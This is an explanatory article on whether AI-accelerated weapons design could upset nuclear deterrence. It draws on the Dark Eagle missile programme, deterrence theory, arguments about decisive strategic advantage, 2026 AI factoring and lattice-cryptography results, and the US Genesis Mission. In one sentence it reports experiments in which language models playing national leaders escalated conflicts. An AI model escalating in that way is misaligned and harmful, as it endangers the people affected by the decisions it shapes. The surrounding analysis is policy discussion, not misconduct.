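# Strategic instability from AI-accelerated weapons development

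## How weapons are developed and what keeps rivals from war

Engineers develop a weapon by designing, building, testing and revising it, and they usually repeat the cycle. Artificial intelligence (AI) is beginning to shorten parts of that work. If it shortened them a great deal, one nuclear-armed state might acquire new weapons well before its rivals could counter them. Scholars and officials disagree about what would happen then. Their arguments draw on knowledge of how engineers turn an idea into a working weapon and what has so far kept nuclear-armed rivals from attacking each other.

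### One missile, from requirement to certification

A development cycle is one round of designing, building, testing and revising a weapon. The US Army's Dark Eagle is a good example because auditors and testers have documented its troubles in detail. It is a non-nuclear boost-glide missile, in which a two-stage rocket carries a glide body to the edge of space. The glide body then separates and uses aerodynamic lift to extend its range and steer towards the target at five times the speed of sound or more. The Navy is developing the same missile for ships and submarines under the name Conventional Prompt Strike.

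Work starts from a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do. US Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs US nuclear forces, has wanted a non-nuclear way to hit distant, heavily defended targets since the early 2000s, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, traces its glide vehicles back to a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle that it began in the 1970s and flew in 1985. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A glide vehicle followed in 2011, after about four years of work. A later briefing by Sandia National Laboratories (2021) lists two more flights, in 2017 and 2020, around the time the laboratory began handing the design to industry. Sandia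 Lab News (2020) reported that the laboratory's staff carried out most of a development cycle for the 2020 flight. They designed and built the vehicle, simulated the flight beforehand, tested components on the ground and helped with the launch. The vehicle flew to its designated impact point.

The complete missile did worse. In October 2021 the booster failed before the glide body could deploy, so officials called the flight a "no test", and in June 2022 a test of the whole missile failed too. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) explains that engineers need such flights to learn how materials, electronics and airflow behave at sustained temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

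Revising the missile took most of a year. *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, from the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), describes a campaign that began in late 2023. In spring 2024, the Army reproduced the earlier faults on the ground and checked that its corrections worked. Within weeks, a missile launched successfully and flew more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands. In December 2024, the Army fired one from its own launcher for the first time.

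The last step is certification, when someone other than the designer vouches for the weapon. DOT&E's next *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* assessment found too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle is effective or would survive enemy action. DOT&E expected to have enough only after operational tests end in early 2027. The early flights had not included realistic targets. On 30 November 2026, Forces News reported in *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* that the Army's first battery was nevertheless in service, about three years late.

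Nuclear weapons go through much the same steps, with more formal checkpoints. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Minuteman III ICBM operational test launch*, lists a concept study, a feasibility study, a design definition and cost study, and then full-scale engineering. The process can take years. For the Mk21A, a re-entry vehicle for the next US land-based nuclear missile, the U.S. Air Force planned to mature a preliminary design and begin building prototypes in fiscal 2019. In June 2024 Lockheed Martin (2024) announced a flight test whose data would be used to refine the design. The United States no longer tests warheads with nuclear explosions. It relies on stockpile stewardship, which consists of simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, though some detonate conventional high explosives.

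Dark Eagle's delay is not unusual. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major US programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years and rising. GAO partly blames a linear process in which planners fix every requirement at the start and then measure compliance. Leading companies instead revise requirements as they learn from each round of testing.

### Where AI can enter

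AI is easiest to adopt in the parts of weapons development already done on computers. When analysts set requirements, they trade range against weight and cost across many hypothetical missiles, and software can search more combinations than a team can. In design, AI can propose shapes and write engineering code. In simulation, the characteristic tool is the surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the slow simulation many times, train a model on the results, and then use it to score new shapes almost instantly. The model is reliable only for cases similar to those it was trained on, which makes it less useful for developing radically new weapons.

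Prototyping and flight testing are harder to speed up. AI can help choose which flight tests are worth running and search the data for the cause of a failure, but engineers still have to test whether a coating survives real heat. Certification falls in between, because simulation can replace some tests if someone has checked it against real-world results. DOT&E was still pressing the Army to do that for Dark Eagle.

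Suppose design and simulation take up a share *s* of the development cycle, and AI makes them *k* times faster. The cycle then lasts (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former length. If *s* is 30 per cent and *k* is 10, the cycle shrinks by 27 per cent. Even if design and simulation took no time at all, it would shrink by only 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but the slow physical steps do limit how much the cycle can shrink. A programme can save more time by needing fewer cycles. If better simulation lets a team build two prototypes instead of four, and each round takes as long as before, the programme takes half the time.

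GAO traces Dark Eagle's spoiled tests to faults in missile production and to fire-control and software problems in the Army's launcher. AI coding tools might have caught some of the software faults early. They would have helped less with the shortage of test missiles, which officials attribute to funding cuts, or with the factory's limited output, which is at most six or seven missiles a year against a goal of 12. The Congressional Research Service notes that production problems also delayed the first test of a modified version, so slow production can delay development as well as deployment.

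### Deterrence and the forces that survive

Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that an attack would do it more harm than good. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that a state can do this by showing that the attack would probably fail, or that the consequences would be unacceptable even if it succeeded. Nuclear powers have deterred each other mainly by threatening retaliation, since no defence is likely to stop every warhead.

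The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. States seek it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in silos and building many of them. Counterforce attacks are meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, and they must be nearly perfect. Destroying 95 out of 100 missiles would be a remarkable success by ordinary military standards, but the attacker would still face five missiles, any of which could destroy a city.

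In Fujimoto and Benz's account of the Cold War, the United States began with a large nuclear lead and tried to make it permanent. As the lead narrowed, the aim became secure second-strike forces, and from the early 1960s the two sides lived with mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. Both still sought advantages by putting more warheads on each missile and improving their defences. This created instability, which led to arms control. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

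Dark Eagle carries no nuclear warhead, but weapons like it still affect this balance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz reports the worry that AI-assisted surveillance, combined with faster and more accurate conventional weapons, could put mobile missile launchers at risk. A government that lost its deterrent this way would care little that the weapons used were conventional.

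### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals see no gain in striking first in a crisis and little need to race for new arms. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that the term's proponents had never settled on one definition, and cited three broad uses distinguished by Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative at the New START talks. The narrowest is the most useful here. It combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force.

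Arms-race stability and crisis stability can move in opposite directions. If AI helped both sides design quieter missile submarines, each might spend heavily to keep up with the other, which is bad for arms-race stability, but each force would become harder to destroy, which is good for crisis stability. A sensor that finds submarines would probably damage both kinds of stability. The effect of faster development therefore depends a good deal on which weapons arrive sooner, as well as on the overall pace.

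Governments also want things other than stability. The economist Thomas Schelling did much of the founding work on strategic stability, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that he was at the same time working out how to use nuclear weapons to coerce an adversary, including in a memo to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis. Some governments will want faster weapons development for the leverage it offers.

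The political scientist Robert Jervis supplied another of the field's basic tools in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to feel safe often make its neighbours less safe. Its severity depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easily an attacker can defeat a defender who makes an equal effort. Jervis split this into two questions. The first, which bears on arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, which bears on crises, is whether it is better to strike first or absorb the blow with the forces both sides already have. Jervis also asked whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because if they can, a state can arm for protection without alarming others. Nuclear weapons are an unusual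 case because no state can repel a full attack, but aggression is not worthwhile if the victim can retaliate. Jervis treated this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. For example, a government might learn that its rival will have a working submarine-finding sensor in three years and bomb the laboratory now. A government attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to attack, as when it sees the rival readying missiles for launch tonight and fires first. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Horowitz describes the pressure that strategic stability removes as pressure for a "preventive" strike and, two sentences later, for a "preemptive" one.

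Fast development affects the motives for preventive and pre-emptive war at different times. While a weapon is still in development, rivals may be tempted to attack preventively, and a shorter cycle leaves them less time to bargain, copy the weapon or build a counter. Once the weapon is in service and threatens the other side's retaliatory force, it can make pre-emption more attractive in any later crisis.

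### Two neighbouring questions

Much writing on AI and nuclear risk concerns AI that makes or shapes decisions in battle. Horowitz's essay mostly discusses algorithms that misread a warning sensor, uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons, and officers who trust a machine too much. Horowitz also notes the counterargument that armed forces want systems that work and leaders do not like to limit their own options. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models, playing national leaders in simulations, escalated conflicts. These concerns all involve AI inside existing forces. A missile designed with AI may contain no AI, and its effect on a rival comes from its range, its accuracy and when it enters service.

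The other related concern is that AI will help terrorists build weapons, which depends on whether it lets a novice do what experts achieved long ago. A state laboratory already has experts, test ranges and decades of secret data, so the concern there is whether AI helps it develop something new sooner. A model could be very useful to the novice and nearly useless to the laboratory, or the reverse, so evidence on one is weak evidence on the other. Deterrence also differs, since a state has territory and a government to retaliate against and a small group may have neither.

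### Four views

There are four main positions on how AI-accelerated weapons development affects stability between states. One is that rapid development is destabilising because a sudden lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. On this view, rivals who see such an advantage coming may attack.

The US government officially supports the opposite position, that developing weapons quickly deters rivals. In its November 2025 acquisition strategy, quoted by GAO, the Pentagon promises weapons "at pace to deter and, if necessary, defeat our adversaries". The same month, the government ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI on national laboratory computers.

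A more sceptical camp thinks existing balances will hold despite the change, because retaliatory forces are hard to destroy and rivals adapt. Some would limit development itself. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms control can restrict the development and testing of weapons as well as their deployment, though their proposals concern military AI systems, not ordinary weapons designed with AI's help.

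Much of the disagreement is about facts. The first questions to settle are how much time AI has saved at the US nuclear weapons laboratories and how anyone could measure what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, add to state weapons research. If they add very little, the remaining questions are less urgent. If they add a lot, past surprises in weapons offer some guide to how well deterrence holds up, and the speed of imitation and espionage determines how long a lead lasts. Those answers are needed before asking whether the leading state could defeat a rival's retaliatory force, whether the rival would attack to prevent that, and whether test bans or other limits could slow weapons development.

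## The view that faster weapons design could give one state a decisive advantage

The most ambitious version of this view treats advanced AI as a source of weapons in general. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The only state with such a system could pursue many inventions at once instead of guessing which one will matter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare that state's position to that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

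Hendrycks and colleagues call the possible results superweapons and sort them by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Some would give "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals but leaves them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices that knock out electronics, and next-generation drones. Others would give a "strategic monopoly", in which the rivals' nuclear deterrent fails too. Examples include sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose missile submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, a missile defence that stops any retaliation, and a "fog of war machine" that deceives a government so elaborately that it cannot tell what its enemy is doing. They also allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet. They present all of these as possibilities,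 without explaining in the list how an AI system would get from an idea to a working weapon or defence.

### Why a small lead might grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the arguments of other writers who have tried to explain how a state would gain this advantage. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the state with the best systems also improves them fastest, so even a small lead widens. That state then turns its systems to military research and uses the new weapons, or the threat of them, to disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes. All of this assumes that the leading state can control what it has built, which many people who expect equally rapid progress do not believe.

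Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote repeatedly, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, "even against nuclear deterrents". He argues that better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Slow building and testing would normally limit the gain from faster weapons design, but Aschenbrenner supposes that AI speeds up manufacturing as well. His argument is therefore a prediction about an automated industrial economy, and a reader who doubts that AI will speed up manufacturing has little reason to accept his conclusion about missile defence.

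### RAND's "wonder weapons"

Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, presented a more cautious version of this view to the US Senate in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), lists "wonder weapons" first among the five problems. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would match or exceed human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. Such a model might be so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to strike back.

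The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys everything the victim could retaliate with. But in Mitre's example, the victim loses only the ability to retaliate by cyberattack. A nuclear-armed victim could still use its missiles, unless the attack also reached the systems that control them.

Mitre did not claim to know that any of this will happen. He called the pace of progress towards AGI "uncertain and hotly debated" and argued only that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be serious enough to plan for. In a video published with the testimony, Mitre urged officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which means finding out whether any exist. The testimony also contains a reason to doubt that being first is worth so much. Under the second of the five problems, Mitre notes that in past military innovations the ability to adopt a technology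 mattered more than making the breakthrough.

### What would make an advantage decisive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if the leap in military capability were extremely rapid or discontinuous and also undermined existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They are critics of a race to superintelligence, and they grant its premises to show that the race would still be self-defeating.

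A leap in weapons capability has to be sudden to give one state a decisive advantage, because military advantage is relative. If capability improves gradually, other states can start their own projects and keep up. They can also see the danger early and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues build on this possibility in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

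The size of the speed-up matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two rivals each need 12 years to develop a new generation of weapons, about the US average, and AI cuts that time by 27 per cent for one of them, as in the earlier invented example. That state finishes its first new weapon a little over three years ahead, but needs about 32 years to get a full generation ahead. If AI instead cut the time to a tenth, it would be a generation ahead in 16 months. Both estimates overstate the leader's advantage if the rival also gets help from AI, since they assume it never does.

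Only the tenfold case looks like the leap that Katzke and Futerman have in mind. Faster design and simulation could produce it alone only if those stages originally took up at least 90 per cent of development time, or if better simulation removed most of the rounds of building and testing. A three-year lead could still be decisive with the right kind of weapon. For example, a state that could reliably destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces would not need three years to exploit that ability. The view therefore depends more on one exceptional weapon when the speed-up is smaller.

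### Two clocks

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) raise a similar worry without assuming superintelligence. They start from how defence planners work. The United States expects to keep its next land-based nuclear missile and its Columbia-class missile submarines in service until late this century. To buy them sensibly, planners have to estimate what science will offer an enemy over those decades, because a weapon can become obsolete, as the U-boat did.

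Planners have relied on the United States developing its defences in step with advances in science and technology, which determine what an adversary might be able to do. A submarine that takes 11 years to build is a reasonable purchase if the means of finding it are 50 years away, but not if they are five years away.

Generous and colleagues argue that AI is speeding up the second clock while the first stays slow. Builders began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. For evidence that science has sped up, they imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 trying to forecast three fields from the rate of progress at the time:

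- Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has already achieved would have arrived in the 2070s.
- FourCastNet, a learned weather model, runs up to 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. If computers had simply gone on doubling in speed every 18 months, that gain would have taken until 2045.
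- Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic structures a year. An AI system identified nearly 400,000, which would have taken more than a century.

These are large jumps, but all three are in computer prediction. FourCastNet is a surrogate model, so its equivalent in weapons work would speed up one step of the development cycle. The new materials are mostly predictions too. Before one becomes tank armour, chemists have to make it and engineers have to learn to produce it by the tonne.

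The argument also leaves out the time the adversary would need to field new systems. If defeating an American submarine took a new fleet of sensor ships, the adversary would have to build the fleet, and AI would help with that about as much as it helped the United States modify the submarine. The danger arises when the attack can be fielded faster than the fix, which could happen if new software allowed existing sensors to pick out a signal they had been recording all along.

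### Problems whose answers are cheap to check

Generous and colleagues think a surprise might come from problems that are well defined, need PhD-level expertise from several fields, and have solutions that are inexpensive to check. For these problems, they think AI overturns research organisations' long-held assumption that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem costs too much. Their examples are designing shaped charges (explosives formed to focus their energy into a penetrating jet), finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles, and finding code-breaking algorithms.

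Generous and colleagues compare the cost of looking for new ways to break RSA with and without AI. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring, or recovering two large prime numbers from their product. They imagine six mathematicians from different fields who each earn $20,000 a month and together come up with one promising new approach to factoring a year. They put the cost at perhaps a million dollars for a long shot (the salaries alone come to $1.44 million) and add that real progress is much slower. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand novel factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

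At $300 per thousand, each attempt by the agents costs 30 cents, and the team's idea costs 4.8 million times as much. The agents are therefore better value if each attempt has more than about one five-millionth of the team's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, a million attempts would cost $300,000 and give a 63 per cent chance of a breakthrough. The authors call this approach "scientific strip-mining".

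The weak point is *p*, because the formula treats every attempt as an independent draw, but a thousand algorithms from one model could all be variations on the same bad idea. If no fast method exists for ordinary computers, *p* is zero and a bigger budget does not help. Generous and colleagues have a reason to expect some variety. They cite work by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who found that important materials discoveries came much later, in some cases by more than a decade, when the researchers who knew the relevant pieces were several acquaintances apart. A model trained on both literatures can combine those pieces without the researchers having to meet.

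Checking a new method or design is also harder than it first appears. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone can confirm a factorisation by division. But a code-breaking agency wants a faster way to factorise, and a method that works on a 60-digit number may be far too slow on a 600-digit one. To find out, someone has to prove how the running time grows or use a great deal of computing power. Similarly, a computer can rank thousands of shaped-charge designs in an afternoon, but the ranking is only as good as the simulation's match to real explosions.

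### What happened when AI worked on code-breaking

Progress in factoring can be tracked publicly against a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991. The 2020 record, for a number of 829 bits (binary digits), reportedly took several months and tens of thousands of computers. On 3 September 2026, *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had announced the factors of an 862-bit number that day. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) later gave the factors of an 896-bit number, found on 19 September with Claude, the AI model made by Weis's employer, Anthropic.

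Neither of the two factoring records set 16 days apart needed a new algorithm, although their pace looks like the acceleration that the Los Alamos authors predicted. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and used idle machines. The 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which tracks the record, classes the year's results as "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that a standard 2048-bit key is still about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number Weis factored. At the same efficiency, factoring that key would take roughly a trillion GPU-years.

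The agents saved a lot of skilled engineering time but brought the keys people actually use barely any closer to being broken. Weapons laboratories would welcome that kind of help, but it does not produce a strategic surprise.

Later results came closer to discovery. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack old 1024-bit RSA keys, while keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5 and says a single forgery needs four billion queries.

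At the end of the month, Anthropic published newer research in which unreleased Claude models found an attack on lattice cryptography, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Lattice systems are a leading replacement for RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break, and the new attack would itself need a quantum computer. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers set up to assess such claims, the security of certain lattice systems grows much more slowly with size than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of reach.

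This is good evidence for half of the Los Alamos argument, because AI did find a new algorithm, on a problem that intelligence agencies care about, within about a year of the paper. But nobody can use the discovery as a weapon. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon and does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Defenders now have a warning, and CIRG advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to build systems in which they can replace a broken component quickly. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that the US National Security Agency and several large technology companies urged a fast move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

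### From a discovery to a usable weapon

Code-breaking is one of the best examples of how faster design could give a state a decisive advantage, because a working algorithm is almost the finished product, while most weapons still have to be manufactured. But the weapons that AI could deliver fastest are generally not the ones that would be decisive against a nuclear power. A state might develop and use a cyberweapon within weeks because it is software, but Hendrycks and colleagues place cyberweapons among the weapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact. A missile defence good enough to stop retaliation would end deterrence, but it would need radars, a huge stock of interceptors and years of flight tests.

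The exceptions, which deserve the most attention, are weapons that could both arrive quickly and threaten a state's ability to retaliate. Software might find submarines or mobile launchers in data from existing sensors, and a cyberattack might stop a launch order from getting through. Generous and colleagues mention new ways of disrupting nuclear command and control among the threats that US government groups and laboratories are now studying.

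Even then, the attacker would have to trust the weapon, and the argument that solutions are easy to check no longer helps. A pair of prime factors can be checked in a second, but a plan to disable every missile a rival owns can't be fully tested in advance. The attacker can test the pieces against its own equipment but cannot rehearse the whole attack on the rival's, so it would learn that the plan had missed a few missiles only during the war. AI could generate ten thousand such plans overnight, and a government could still be unable to tell which, if any, would work.

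### What rivals might be hiding

Generous and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, "AI has not led to a breakthrough with the potential to undermine US military ...". AI has become far better at research since then. A mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes. The statement could be out of date, though the factoring and lattice results do not contradict it.

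They add that public silence "should not provide comfort", since any country with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret. Events in November 2026 showed how little outsiders can tell. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI held important unpublished results on code-breaking, and this grew into a rumour that AI had cracked RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies a set of AI-generated papers from Google as one likely source. Charles Guillemet, a security executive, pointed out that those papers only proved how long the best existing factoring method takes. But Anthropic did have unpublished lattice results, which it had shared with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before the public assessment. A government with a usable attack would have had strong reason to keep it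 secret for much longer.

Silence is not evidence of a breakthrough, either. Generous and colleagues suggest that adversaries are, or soon will be, using AI to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in critical military technologies each week. They call this a reasonable guess and give no evidence for it. They also have a stake in the claim, because they want the government to build a large computing facility for AI agents at the nuclear weapons laboratories, one of which published their paper.

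The case for the facility is nonetheless fairly strong on its own terms. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, so the United States can learn what a rival might achieve only by running the experiment itself. Because the experiment might reveal weaknesses that nobody can fix in time, Generous and colleagues also recommend preparing many different ways to strike back, so that no single discovery could disable them all. They admit this could set off a destabilising arms race.

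## The view that faster weapons design strengthens deterrence

The US government is using AI to speed up weapons design, and its officials argue that this makes war less likely. They reason that a rival has less to gain from building a new weapon if the United States can answer any such weapon quickly. On this view, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe comes mainly from reacting slowly, because a country that needs decades to respond gives others time to profit from a surprise.

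### The Genesis Mission's weapons goals

The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). Its goal for weapons is much more ambitious. In *Genesis Mission*, a revised list of research challenges, department officials promise to cut the development time of weapon components and systems "from years to months", for both conventional and nuclear weapons. They expect this to "sustain a decisive advantage in the pace of weapons innovation". This falls short of claiming a decisive strategic advantage, since a state could design weapons faster than its rivals and still be unable to disarm them.

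The plan is to give AI agents much of the routine design work. To design a new nose cone, for example, an engineer has to turn the requirement into simulation settings and divide the shape into a mesh of small cells, so that a computer can calculate the heat and stress in each. The engineer then runs the simulation and picks out the results that matter. Agents would do most of this and also propose the physical tests likely to yield the most information. Other software would coordinate the agents, while physicists and engineers monitored and steered the work.

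The size of this change depends on what would take months instead of years. The promise is believable for a single part, but speeding up one part might barely speed up delivery of a missile with thousands. For a complete major weapon, cutting GAO's 12-year average to 11 months would be a thirteenfold speed-up, large enough to count as the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman describe. The department gives no deadline and no baseline for checking the promise. It calls large metal castings and forgings a key bottleneck, and AI can help there only up to a point, because foundries still have to pour the castings even if software makes them easier to pour.

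The department justifies the effort by citing its rivals' "clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development", but gives no examples. In a companion challenge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, would use AI to plan experiments and turn their results into design and production decisions sooner. The department expects this to "shift the strategic calculus of peer adversaries". It does not say in which direction, and most of the disagreement about this view is over whether the shift would strengthen or weaken deterrence.

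### How the goals changed in 2026

The revised list is undated but almost certainly comes from July 2026. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the administration presented the weapons-design challenge on 22 July, as part of an expansion from the Department of Energy to more than 15 agencies. The revised list describes the same expansion.

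The original list came out on 12 February and covered only the Department of Energy's own work. Seven of the list's 26 challenges concerned nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Several of these were defensive, such as tracing nuclear material to its source. The one closest to weapons design, described in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, was a plan to improve the handoff between the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and the plants that make them.

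Speed was already a goal in February, when the department promised new nuclear weapons in a fraction of the usual time and cost, and even "a revolution in weapons design and production". But it described the main benefit as finishing modernisation programmes on time and within budget. By July, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had joined, and the list had 33 challenges. The July list adds conventional weapons, a challenge about design itself, and the aim of staying faster than rivals. Both lists include a challenge about materials for nuclear weapons, but "timely delivery" in the February version became "rapid delivery" in July.

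The White House described the new challenge more mildly than the Department of Energy did. Both included weapon components and systems in its title, but the White House put it under "Building American Industrial Strength" and described work only on components. The department listed it under protection from emerging threats and described work on full systems too. A foreign analyst who read both would probably plan for the broader version.

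Spending is a poor guide to which version is right. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) reports that the Department of War expects to commit more than $200 million to Genesis in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. But the main project this money will fund is in biosecurity, and the totals do not show how much will go to weapons design.

### Answering new weapons quickly

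In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Williams (2026) makes the most direct public argument that faster weapons design strengthens deterrence. The United States has long wanted to be able to field new nuclear weapons quickly when an unexpected threat appears, but thermonuclear warheads take years to develop. Williams thinks AI and 3D printing can shorten that time, and offers Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the weapons laboratories made with both, as a proof of concept.

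Williams wants to speed up planned warhead upgrades and devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already in the programme, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. The argument is that if the United States can quickly field nuclear weapons tailored to a particular need, rivals have less reason to seek an advantage with novel nuclear weapons of their own. Williams hopes to discourage rivals from developing such weapons at all, which defence planners call dissuasion, as distinct from ordinary deterrence, which discourages an attack.

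Suppose a new Russian weapon would bring an advantage worth *v* a year until the United States countered it *T* years later. Russia would gain *vT*, so the weapon would be worth building only if *vT* exceeded its cost, *C*. If faster design cut *T* from ten years to two, the gain would fall by 80 per cent, and some weapons would no longer be worth building.

But *T* runs from the day Russia fields the weapon to the day the United States fields its answer. Suppose the United States needs a year to notice the weapon, three years to design an answer and six years to produce and deploy it. If AI cut the design work to three months, *T* would fall only from ten years to seven and a quarter, and Russia's gain would fall by about 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Williams also wants faster production. Good intelligence would help too, because starting on the answer a year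 earlier shortens *T* as much as designing it a year faster.

AI could also make the Russian weapon cheaper. If *C* fell by the same proportion as *T*, Russia's decision would not change. So the argument works only while the United States has sped up more than its rivals have.

The American response must also cancel the rival's advantage, and a new warhead often would not. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A tailored American warhead would not stop the torpedo, and the United States' existing retaliatory force already deters Russia from using it. Quick tailoring is more useful when a rival thinks it has found a gap in the other side's options.

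The United States tried something like this before the current AI models existed. In 2018, the first Trump administration called for a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles, the W76-2, because it worried that Russia might think it could use a small nuclear weapon without facing a proportionate reply. Engineers modified an existing warhead instead of designing a new one, so the Navy was able to deploy it quickly, by early 2020. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the W76-2 changed Russian plans. Russia continued with its torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but it had started both long before the W76-2, so this is weak evidence against Williams's view.

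### Is a "capabilities race" an arms race?

Williams says the United States is in "a capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on advanced science and manufacturing. Williams denies that this is an arms race and considers the matched nuclear build-ups of the Cold War the wrong comparison.

Designing warheads faster is different from building more of them. The United States could halve the time it takes to design a warhead without adding one to its stockpile, and a design on a laboratory computer can't destroy anything. A competition in design speed might also cost much less than a competition in warhead numbers.

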